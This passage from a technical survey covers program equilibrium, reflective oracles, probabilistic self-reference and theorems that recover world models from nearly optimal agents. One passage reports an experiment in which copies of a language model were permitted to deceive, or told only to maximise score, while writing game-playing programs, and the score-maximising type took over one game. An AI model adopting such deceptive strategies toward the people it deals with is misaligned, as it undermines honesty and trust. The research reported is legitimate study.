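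No step adds uncertainties together, so the 99% standard still holds. Demski sketched this idea in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* with the warning "too good to be true? Please check my math". Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to build it into a logic in which agents reason about their own probabilities, but later added a note endorsing only "some of the core intuitions". A forum page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the application to cooperation as something that would follow "if it works out".

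Even if the mathematics works, the rule is exploitable. When a program using it faces a constant defector, it is sure that they won't both cooperate. If it knows this about itself, T is again true because its first half is false, so the program cooperates and its owner gets 0. FairBot avoids this mistake because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, whereas T covers only what would happen if the programs were 99% sure of mutual cooperation.

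Duclaux and colleagues instead relaxed the assumption that each program knows which opponent it faces. Their programs still use proofs, but each receives only a probability for each of eight possible opponents. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with, if it knew their identity, have a total probability of at least α. With α = 0.8, and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 1, cooperation required complete information. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on assuming that the short consistency proofs don't exist. The programs can also now be exploited, because a defector may look like a program that provably cooperates.

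### Simulating the opponent

A program could run the opponent's code and copy the result instead of proving what the opponent will do. However, two such programs would simulate each other forever. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by cooperating without simulating the opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. This resembles tit-for-tat in a repeated game, where cooperating without simulating corresponds to the first move.

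When two copies meet, each simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the chance that they are still running after n simulations is (1−ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows for any ε above zero. The innermost copy cooperates and every copy above it does the same, so both programs cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1−ε)/ε, which is 99 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability q against Oesterheld's. The simulated program also cooperates with probability q, so Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q. With the payoffs above, a player's average score is 1, plus 3 times the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player does. The other player therefore scores

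1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, this is highest when q = 1, so the other player can't do better than always cooperating. At exactly 2/3, every q gives the same score. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3, as Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

Against a constant defector, the program's owner loses ε points on average, so safety falls smoothly as ε rises. Making ε ten times smaller cuts this loss to a tenth but makes the simulations about ten times longer. At ε = 0, two copies of the program never finish simulating each other.

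Oesterheld's program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, Oesterheld's program will too, since that program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that Oesterheld's program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates as well. PrudentBot, however, will defect if it requires certainty that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, because Oesterheld's program cooperates with such a program with probability ε. The two can cooperate only if the probability of defection that PrudentBot requires is at most 1 − ε.

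Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation is more practical than proof, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But the simulation method doesn't generally extend to three or more players. If each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation that doesn't stop starts two more. If each simulation independently stops with probability ε = 0.01, the chance that the process ever ends is only about 1%.

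### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can read an opponent's code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

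A program that relied on such predictions would sometimes cooperate with a defector, so it would lack FairBot's guarantee. The test was also easier than FairBot's problem in one respect, because the opponent was fixed and the models never had to predict a program that was itself predicting them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The copies revised their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous code. In each stage, the programs played ten rounds and could read each other's current code, though they did so much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to rely on the history of play, much like tit-for-tat. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about one-shot games, which have no such history.

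The results also depended on the instructions. Some copies were told to maximise their score without deception, some were told they could deceive, and some were told only to maximise their score. In a simulation where more successful types spread, populations of the honest type and of the deceptive type were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the type told only to maximise its score always took over.

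Language models can also write the proofs. In about two months, models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. Lean checks every step, so an error by the model can't produce a false theorem. The programs in those theorems are only a few lines long, though, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory can apply to large neural networks.

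## Probabilistic self-reference and reflective oracles

The programs in the last section reason about what a proof system can prove. An agent that tried to reason, in its own language, about which sentences of that language are true would run into a stricter limit, which Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Two constructions avoid this kind of limit. The exact version of each is impossible, but a slightly weaker, approximate version works.

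### Tarski's theorem

A language that can express arithmetic can refer to its own sentences through numbers assigned to them. Tarski proved that such a language can't contain a predicate "true" that applies to exactly those of its sentences that are true. If it did, it could express the liar sentence L, "L is not true." If L is true, then it is not true. If L is not true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true.

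Allowing a small error doesn't help. Suppose the language instead has a score between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which should be 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. Consider the sentence "My score is below 0.5." If it is true, its score should be 1 but is below 0.5. If it is false, its score should be 0 but is at least 0.5. The error is at least 0.5 in both cases.

*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two standard responses to the liar paradox. The more popular one is to discuss whether a language's sentences are true only in a separate, richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. But then the language can't express which sentences are undefined, and many harmless self-referential sentences become undefined too.

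### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing truth with probability. Their system gives a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of its language, including sentences about P itself. P is coherent and assigns probability 1 to the system's axioms and everything that follows from them.

Ideally, the probability P(φ) that a system assigns to a sentence φ would lie between two numbers exactly when the system is certain that it does. A forum post, *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, explains why this is impossible, using a sentence G defined as "P(G) is below 1."

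- If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain that it is. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of G, and so certain that P(G) is below 1. P(G) must then really be below 1.

Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction. Their reflection principle is that for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.5." If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that P(G) is above 0.5, which would make P(G) equal to 0. The same argument rules out every other value except 0.5.

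When P(G) = 0.5, the system assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.5. But it assigns probability 0.5 to P(G) being slightly below 0.5, and probability 0.5 to P(G) being exactly 0.5 or slightly above. These probabilities are consistent because any finite number of such limits leaves some room below 0.5.

The inequalities have to be strict. If the principle also covered 0.5 ≤ P(G) ≤ 0.5, the system would be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.5. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

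The system can therefore know its own probabilities to within any ε above zero, but not exactly. The remaining error can still make it certain of something false. For example, P(G) is 1 under the one-way principle, but the system is certain that P(G) is below 1. It is also certain that P(G) is above 0.999999, and the same holds for any number below 1 that one can name, so the mistake is smaller than any ε above zero.

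*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) points out that two natural rules for truth lead to a contradiction when a language can refer to itself. Stated for certainty, the rules are that whatever the system is certain of is true, and that the system is certain of whatever it can prove. Christiano and colleagues' system has to give up at least one of these rules, and it gives up the first and keeps the second.

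### Kakutani's theorem

The proof that such a system exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. This theorem extends Brouwer's, which is used to set the prices of a logical inductor, from functions that assign each point a single point to functions that assign each point a set of points. If the space is compact and convex, and every assigned set is convex and nonempty, then some point belongs to its own set, provided that the sets also meet a continuity condition. The condition is that when a sequence of points converges, and members chosen from their sets converge too, the limit of those members belongs to the set assigned to the limit point.

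Here a point is a coherent assignment of probabilities to all sentences. Each assignment Q corresponds to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the correct bounds on Q's probabilities. For example, if Q(φ) is 0.5, every assignment in the set gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) is between 0.4 and 0.6". An assignment that belongs to its own set gives probability 1 to the correct bounds on its own probabilities, which is the reflection principle.

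Strict inequalities matter here too, because if Q(φ) lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so does the probability of φ under every assignment close enough to Q. Any requirement that applies in the limit therefore already applied shortly before it. This would fail under a non-strict principle. The values 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on approach 0.5 without reaching it, so a requirement to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.5 would apply only in the limit, where some members could suddenly drop out.

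The theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists, but no program could compute one, even roughly, for the same reason that no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic. Logical inductors are computable, but they reach such an assignment only in the limit. For example, their price for "my price today is below $0.50" tends to $0.50.

### What the system can't believe about itself

A system that obeys the reflection principle can't believe that it does. The sentence G, defined as "P(G) is below 0.5", shows part of the problem. The system gives a 50% chance to P(G) being slightly below 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, the principle would require the system to be certain of G, but the system knows that P(G) is about 0.5. So it can give at most a 50% chance to the claim that it obeys the principle.

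Another sentence reduces this to zero. Let R be the claim that the system is coherent and obeys the reflection principle, and let H be the sentence "If R is true, then P(H) is below 1."

1. Suppose R is true and P(H) is below 1. By the principle, the system is certain that P(H) is below 1. But then it is certain of H, so P(H) is 1. This is a contradiction, so if R is true, P(H) must be 1.
2. The system can follow this argument, so in its view H can be true only if R is false. Therefore P(H) = 1 − P(R).
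3. If P(R) were above zero, P(H) would be below 1. The system actually obeys the principle, so it would be certain that P(H) is below 1, and therefore certain of H. This contradicts P(H) being below 1.

So P(R) is zero. The system is certain that R is false, although R is an accurate description of it.

For any particular sentence φ and any ε above zero, the agent can be certain of the looser claim that if P(φ) lies between a and b, then it is more than 1 − ε sure that P(φ) lies between a − ε and b + ε. But being certain of this for each sentence separately doesn't make the agent certain of the general claim about all sentences.

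*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the 2013 post that announced the result, explains the problem that motivated the work. Löb's theorem seems to prevent an AI that relies on proofs from trusting a successor that uses the same mathematics. The post expressed hope that probabilities would remove this obstacle but warned that they had not yet done so. An agent that is certain it doesn't obey the reflection principle has no obvious reason to trust a successor that relies on that principle.

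A comment on the post raises another difficulty, about choices. Let G be "P(G) is below 0.1," so that P(G) is 0.1. An agent can take either $5 or a gamble that pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. The gamble is worth about $9. But suppose the agent evaluates each option by what is probably true if it takes that option. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the reflection principle hardly restricts its beliefs about what would be true if it gambled. It can believe that G would then probably be true, so the $5 looks better and the agent takes it, as it expected.

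### Reflective oracles

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If each could predict the other's choice, Ann would match Ben's choice and Ben would differ from Ann's, which cannot both happen. If each runs the other's code to make the prediction, neither program ever finishes.

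A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't solve this. Ann could use it to predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that also use the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that does solve it. Programs can toss coins and can ask the oracle whether a program M outputs 1 with probability above p, even if M itself consults the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always answers as follows:

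- yes, if M outputs 1 with probability above p;
- no, if M outputs 1 with probability below p;
- yes or no at random, with any odds, if the probability is exactly p.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion, so its answers switch from yes to no at some p between 0.3 and 0.5.

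A reflective oracle avoids the liar paradox by randomising. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. Every reflective oracle has to answer this question with even odds. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

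### Agents that consult the same oracle

An agent can use the oracle to make the best choice between two actions with a single question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and takes action 1 if the oracle confirms that this probability is above one half. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle can answer at random, but then it doesn't matter which action the agent takes. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

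The agent calculates u₀ and u₁ by replacing its own action in a model of the world and working out what would follow. Because it doesn't treat the action as evidence, it avoids the mistake with the $5. The model can contain other agents that use the same oracle, and the agent can treat them like any other part of the world.

If the oracle's answers make Ben choose heads 60% of the time in matching pennies, Ann wins 60% of the time with heads and 40% with tails. The program she asks about therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle's answer must always make her choose heads. Ben then does best to choose tails every time, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' choices form an equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions reflectively.

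Here the equilibrium follows from each agent's own reasoning about the world, whereas most equilibrium theory treats the players as special and starts with a list of them. But the agents need to share an oracle, which partly replaces the common knowledge assumed in earlier sections. On a dry day, Ann and Ben's choice between the café and the beach has three equilibria: both go to the café, both go to the beach, or each goes to the beach with probability two thirds. Each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads them to it. If Ann and Ben used different oracles, Ann might go to the café while Ben went to the beach and lost $2, even though each had chosen correctly given what their own oracle predicted.

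The equilibrium result degrades smoothly if the oracle is slightly unreliable. Suppose its answers are guaranteed to be correct only when the true probability differs from p by more than δ. Since the agent's question halves the difference in utility, a wrong answer can make the agent choose the worse action only when the two actions' utilities differ by at most 2δ. The agents therefore still reach a 2δ-equilibrium.

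### Learning to predict equally powerful opponents

So far the agents have known each other's programs, but Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game can also learn to predict each other. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero.

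The grain of truth assumption is hard to meet because a player's best reply to beliefs over a class of strategies is usually outside that class. Kalai and Lehrer give a small example where this problem doesn't arise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, take all the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent uses, one of them is a best reply. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat to the class.

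Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a very large class of strategies that solves the problem. It contains every strategy that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies. A player can use a weighted mixture of the whole class as its beliefs. A program with the oracle can compute both this mixture and the best reply to it, so both belong to the class.

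In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) completed the argument that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to this class and explained why earlier impossibility results don't rule this out. John Nachbar's result applies only if, for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks actions that the randomised one takes with at least some fixed probability. The new class doesn't meet this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find out what the t-th program on a list would do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic program on the list therefore differs from this strategy in at least one round.

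Dean Foster and Peyton Young object that a rational player randomises in matching pennies only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Tiny random shifts in the payoffs almost always break such ties, so the players stop randomising and become predictable, and each has a reason to exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class has only countably many members and can't represent arbitrary random shifts. The oracle can also create exact ties, because it decides how to treat programs that never stop. This answers the objection within the theory, but the players then randomise only because the oracle balances their beliefs perfectly.

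Learning can fail when the players don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever in matching pennies, and Ben always chooses heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Ben could win every round by choosing tails, tails, heads, but he thinks that departing from his routine would very likely leave him with nothing forever. Ann has a similar fear. Neither tests these beliefs, so they never reach an equilibrium, although both give the truth a positive probability.

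Thompson sampling adds enough exploration to prevent this. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, then picks again. How long it acts on each hypothesis depends on how patient it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, everything after the first 459 steps carries only about 1% of the total weight. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game where all the agents do this, the probability that a given agent's strategy is within ε of its best reply tends to 100%, for every ε above zero. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never come up.

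Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones instead of planning them. Its beliefs are consistent only if its own strategy is among those it considers possible, as it is with a reflective oracle.

The same property helps with pure prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by mixing all the hypotheses in a class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. When the hypotheses are the ordinary computable ones, the predictor is not computable. Giving every program a stronger deterministic oracle doesn't solve this, because the new predictor can't be computed even with that oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a class that contains its own best predictor.

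Kusum's predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, such as "every second bit repeats the one before," even if nothing can predict the other bits. The ordinary version can fail to learn such a rule. If the rule takes K bits to describe, given the predictor's own forecasts, then following it would have reduced the predictor's total logarithmic loss by at most K + C bits, where C is a constant. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least one bit to that loss. So if K + C is 100, the predictor makes that mistake on the repeated bits at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

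### Computing an oracle in the limit

All these results assume that the agents have a reflective oracle, so it matters whether a program can approximate one. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of approximation. A program can estimate a number if it can produce an answer as accurate as we ask for. It can compute a number in the limit if its successive guesses get arbitrarily close to the number, even if we never know how close the current guess is.

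Whether a given program ever stops is computable only in the limit. We can run the program and guess "no" until it stops, then change the guess to "yes." The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no," we can't tell whether it is final.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit but that none is computable outright. To see why none is computable, suppose a program could calculate the oracle's chance of answering yes to within one third. We could then write a second program that calculates the chance that the oracle answers yes when asked whether this second program outputs 1. It outputs 0 if that calculated chance is above one half, and 1 otherwise. The second program uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer correctly with certainty. Since the calculation is off by at most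 one third, its result is above one half if the correct answer is yes and below one half if it is no. The second program therefore outputs 0 if it outputs 1, and 1 if it outputs 0, which is a contradiction.

The same argument rules out any error below one half, so the failure is abrupt. It also shows that the slightly unreliable oracle that gave a 2δ-equilibrium is not computable for any δ below one half, even though the agents lose little utility when the oracle is relaxed in that way.

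The program that computes an oracle in the limit lists all questions and builds a series of partial oracles. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, a k-partial oracle answers only the first k questions, and it answers yes to each with a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). Rounding a true reflective oracle's probabilities to the nearest such multiple changes each one by at most 2^(−k−1). For k = 10, the partial oracle answers the first ten questions with probabilities that are multiples of 1/1,024, and the rounding error is at most 1/2,048.

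1. The algorithm runs each program in the first k questions for at most k steps, using the partial oracle's answers. It treats a program as having no output if it takes longer or asks a question that isn't on the list yet. It also slightly lowers the probability of each answer to allow for rounding, so it never overestimates the chance of an output.
2. It checks that the partial oracle's answers agree with these results. For example, if a program has already output 1 with probability above p, the answer about p must be a definite yes.
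3. If the answers pass, the algorithm adds the next question and looks for a (k+1)-partial oracle that also passes and changes each earlier answer by at most 2^(−k−1).
4. If there isn't one, it goes back and tries a different partial oracle at an earlier stage.

The search can't get stuck forever, because a true reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that the limit is a reflective oracle.

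The algorithm may have to go back past stage k, so 2^(−k−1) is not an error bound on its answers at that stage. Suppose the fifth question is about a program that runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. A partial oracle that answers no will pass every check until k reaches a million, and then the algorithm has to return to the fifth question and start again from there. If the algorithm never had to go back past stage k again, all later changes to an answer would add up to at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + …, which is 2^(−k), so the answers at stage 10 would be within 1/1,024 of their final values.

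No program can calculate, for every question, a stage of the search after which the answer stays within one third of its final value. If one could, we could compute the oracle to within one third by running the search to that stage and reading off the answer. So the search has no computable rate of convergence, and neither does any other method of computing a reflective oracle in the limit. Leike and colleagues compare such a method to an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

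The ε-equilibrium results have the same problem. The Thompson-sampling strategies are computable in the limit because the oracle is, but each of their choices is the limit of a series of guesses that converges at no known rate. The theorem that the strategies approach an ε-equilibrium gives no rate either. An agent that acted on its current guesses would have no guarantee, however long it had computed.

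Wyeth and colleagues regard the shared oracle as the least realistic assumption. People have roughly similar computing power, and any chain of "Ann thinks that Ben thinks" has to end somewhere, so a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it ends. But it is hard to explain why strangers would end it the same way. Wyeth and colleagues tentatively suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

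Computing the oracle's answers is much easier when there are only finitely many questions. Suppose the programs consult the oracle only about each other, each at most B times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn n such questions into a game with n(2B + 1) players, in which any equilibrium gives reflective answers. For ten questions and at most three calls per program, the game has 70 players. Ten of them, one for each question, choose between yes and no, and earn more from yes exactly when the program in their question outputs 1 with probability above p. Another 30 act as independent copies of these ten, so that a program can ask the same question several times. The last 30 play a variant of matching pennies against the copies, which in equilibrium makes each copy choose yes with the same probability as the player it copies. Any method of finding equilibria therefore produces the answers, and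 the lack of a computable rate applies only to an oracle for all programs at once.

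## World models recovered from agents that are only nearly optimal

The agents in the last section choose their actions by consulting a model of the world. Conversely, other theorems show that if an agent does well enough, it must have such a model, or at least an observer could work one out from its choices. This idea is disputed in robotics, where Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

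### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model.

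Someone who always keeps an umbrella open stays dry every day, so the outcome is perfectly predictable. The rule "open the umbrella" counts as a model because it gives a fixed response to every kind of weather, but it contains no information about the weather. Relaxing the theorem's conditions would not help, because its conclusion is nearly empty even when they hold exactly. Later theorems reach stronger conclusions by requiring the agent to do well in many different situations.

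### Adapting to changes in the environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps doing well when someone changes its environment. A causal model specifies what directly causes what, and how likely each effect is given its causes. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition that an agent that copes with every disturbance must account for whatever influences its reward, whatever influences those things, and so on.

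Suppose an agent earns $1 for saying correctly whether a lawn is wet, and the lawn is wet on 80% of mornings. An experimenter announces that, with probability q, they will dry the lawn first. The chance of a wet lawn is then 0.8(1−q), and a perfect agent changes its answer from "wet" to "dry" when this falls below one half, at q = 37.5%. An observer who sees the answer change there can calculate that the original chance was 0.5/0.625, or 80%. Repeating the test with a sprinkler forced on, then off, shows how the sprinkler affects the chance of a wet lawn.

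Suppose the agent's average winnings may fall short of the best possible by up to 2 cents. When it changes its answer, the average winnings from the two answers must differ by at most 2 cents, so the chance of a wet lawn must be between 0.49 and 0.51. If the change comes at q = 37.5%, the original chance was between 0.784 and 0.816. Halving the allowed shortfall halves the width of this range.

Richens and Everitt prove more generally that one can infer an approximate causal model of everything that influences the agent's reward from its choices under all mixtures of simple changes. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero for a perfect agent and grow linearly with regret while regret is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the model. In the lawn example, a sprinkler that raised the chance of a wet lawn only from 80% to 81% could go undetected. Conversely, an agent with a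 slightly wrong causal model can make choices with regret proportional to the model's error.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include environments with a variable that affects how spread out the rewards are but not their average, because an agent that maximises its average reward can ignore that variable. The agent also has to know which change has occurred, and its decision must not affect the environment. Forecasting and diagnosis meet this last condition, but driving doesn't. In 2025, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

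### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

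Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens with probability P at each push, and an observer gives it this goal: *either press the red button and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or press the blue button and then have it open more than k times.* The robot has to return to the door after each push, but it can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press. The observer repeats the goal with k rising from 0 to 50. A perfect robot switches from blue to red when k reaches the median number of openings, which is close to 50P.

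An imperfect robot can switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the robot must reach at least 90% of the best success rate. When k is 24, red succeeds 44.4% of the time and blue 55.6%. Red would give only 80% of the best rate, so the robot has to press blue. When k is 25, the two figures are reversed, and it has to press red. An observer who sees the switch at 25 can calculate that P is between about 0.485 and 0.515.

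The theorem gives a general bound. The observer can always find an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

Pressing the button is one sub-goal and each push adds two more, so 50 pushes give a depth of 101. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. This is five times the error of 0.015 in the example because the proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality. That inequality holds for every distribution, so it is loose for most of them.

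### Depth, failure rate and rare events

Some error remains even when the agent is perfect. At a depth of 101, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0 reduces the error bound only from 0.075 to 0.071. Fifty pushes are too few to distinguish P = 0.5 from P = 0.505, so even a perfect robot could make the same choices in both cases.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, has the same bound of 0.075 if it maintains at least that rate up to a depth of 901. For any fixed δ below 1, the bound tends to zero as n grows.

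But few agents may be able to meet that condition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent always makes the same choice for a given state and goal, no failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. For example, suppose the agent mishandles one kind of step, and each such step multiplies its chance of success, relative to a perfect agent's, by 0.99. On a goal that requires the step 230 times, its success rate is less than a tenth of the best possible. For such agents, raising n while δ stays fixed can't drive the error to zero.

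The agent need not learn about rare events. If the door opens only once in a thousand pushes, the error bound at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of the door opening. There is a 95% chance that the door stays shut for all of 50 pushes, so a robot whose model says the door can never open presses the same buttons as one whose model is accurate. This gap in the model could be serious if the rare event is a fire instead of an open door.

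An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. The robot must know which action is most likely to open the door on its next move, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no limit on any single probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, whatever those effects were.

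### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then had them choose between goals of depth up to 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them.

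Low average regret was still enough for the method to work here. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.032 at a depth of 100, then levelled off at 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, it levelled off at 0.155.

The error probably levelled off because the agents' own estimates were slightly wrong. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations, it will be wrong by about 0.03 on average, which matches the error that remained. The method therefore seems to have recovered the agents' beliefs almost perfectly, including their errors.

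But these agents had explicit models from the start. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and used them to choose, although the recovery method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

Richens and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for agents whose model of the world may be wrong. If such an agent is nearly optimal by the standard of its own model, the same bound applies to the difference between the recovered probabilities and the agent's beliefs. This version requires the additional assumption that the agent has a model.

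### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction for failure rates below one half. The limit is necessary for this method because a robot that picked its button by tossing a fair coin would achieve at least half of the best success rate for every k, whatever P was, so its choices would reveal nothing about P. Allowing random choices also loosens the bound, which rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pushes.

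Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully see which state it is in, and even when all states look identical. The goals have no time limit, so a blind robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door 50 times, without knowing whether the door opened. It still has to press the right button at the start, which requires a rough estimate of P.

The result assumes less about what the agent sees, but it places a demanding condition on the agent's goals, which refer to states the agent can't see. If goals referred only to the agent's observations, a robot that always observed the same thing could be optimal without any model. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

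Nayebi allows random choices too, and assumes a limit only on the average regret, so the result limits only the average error. With 50 trials and an average regret of 10%, the main terms of the bound add up to about 0.39 at best, which is too large to be of much use. With 5,000 trials and an average regret of 1%, they can be as low as 0.04.

For agents that see only part of the world, Nayebi states the goals as bets on future observations. Simple bets on whether something will happen are not enough to recover the agent's predictions, because even a perfect bettor would bet on rain whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between a bet on rain and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. The chance at which the agent switches reveals its probability for rain, just as the choice of button reveals P.

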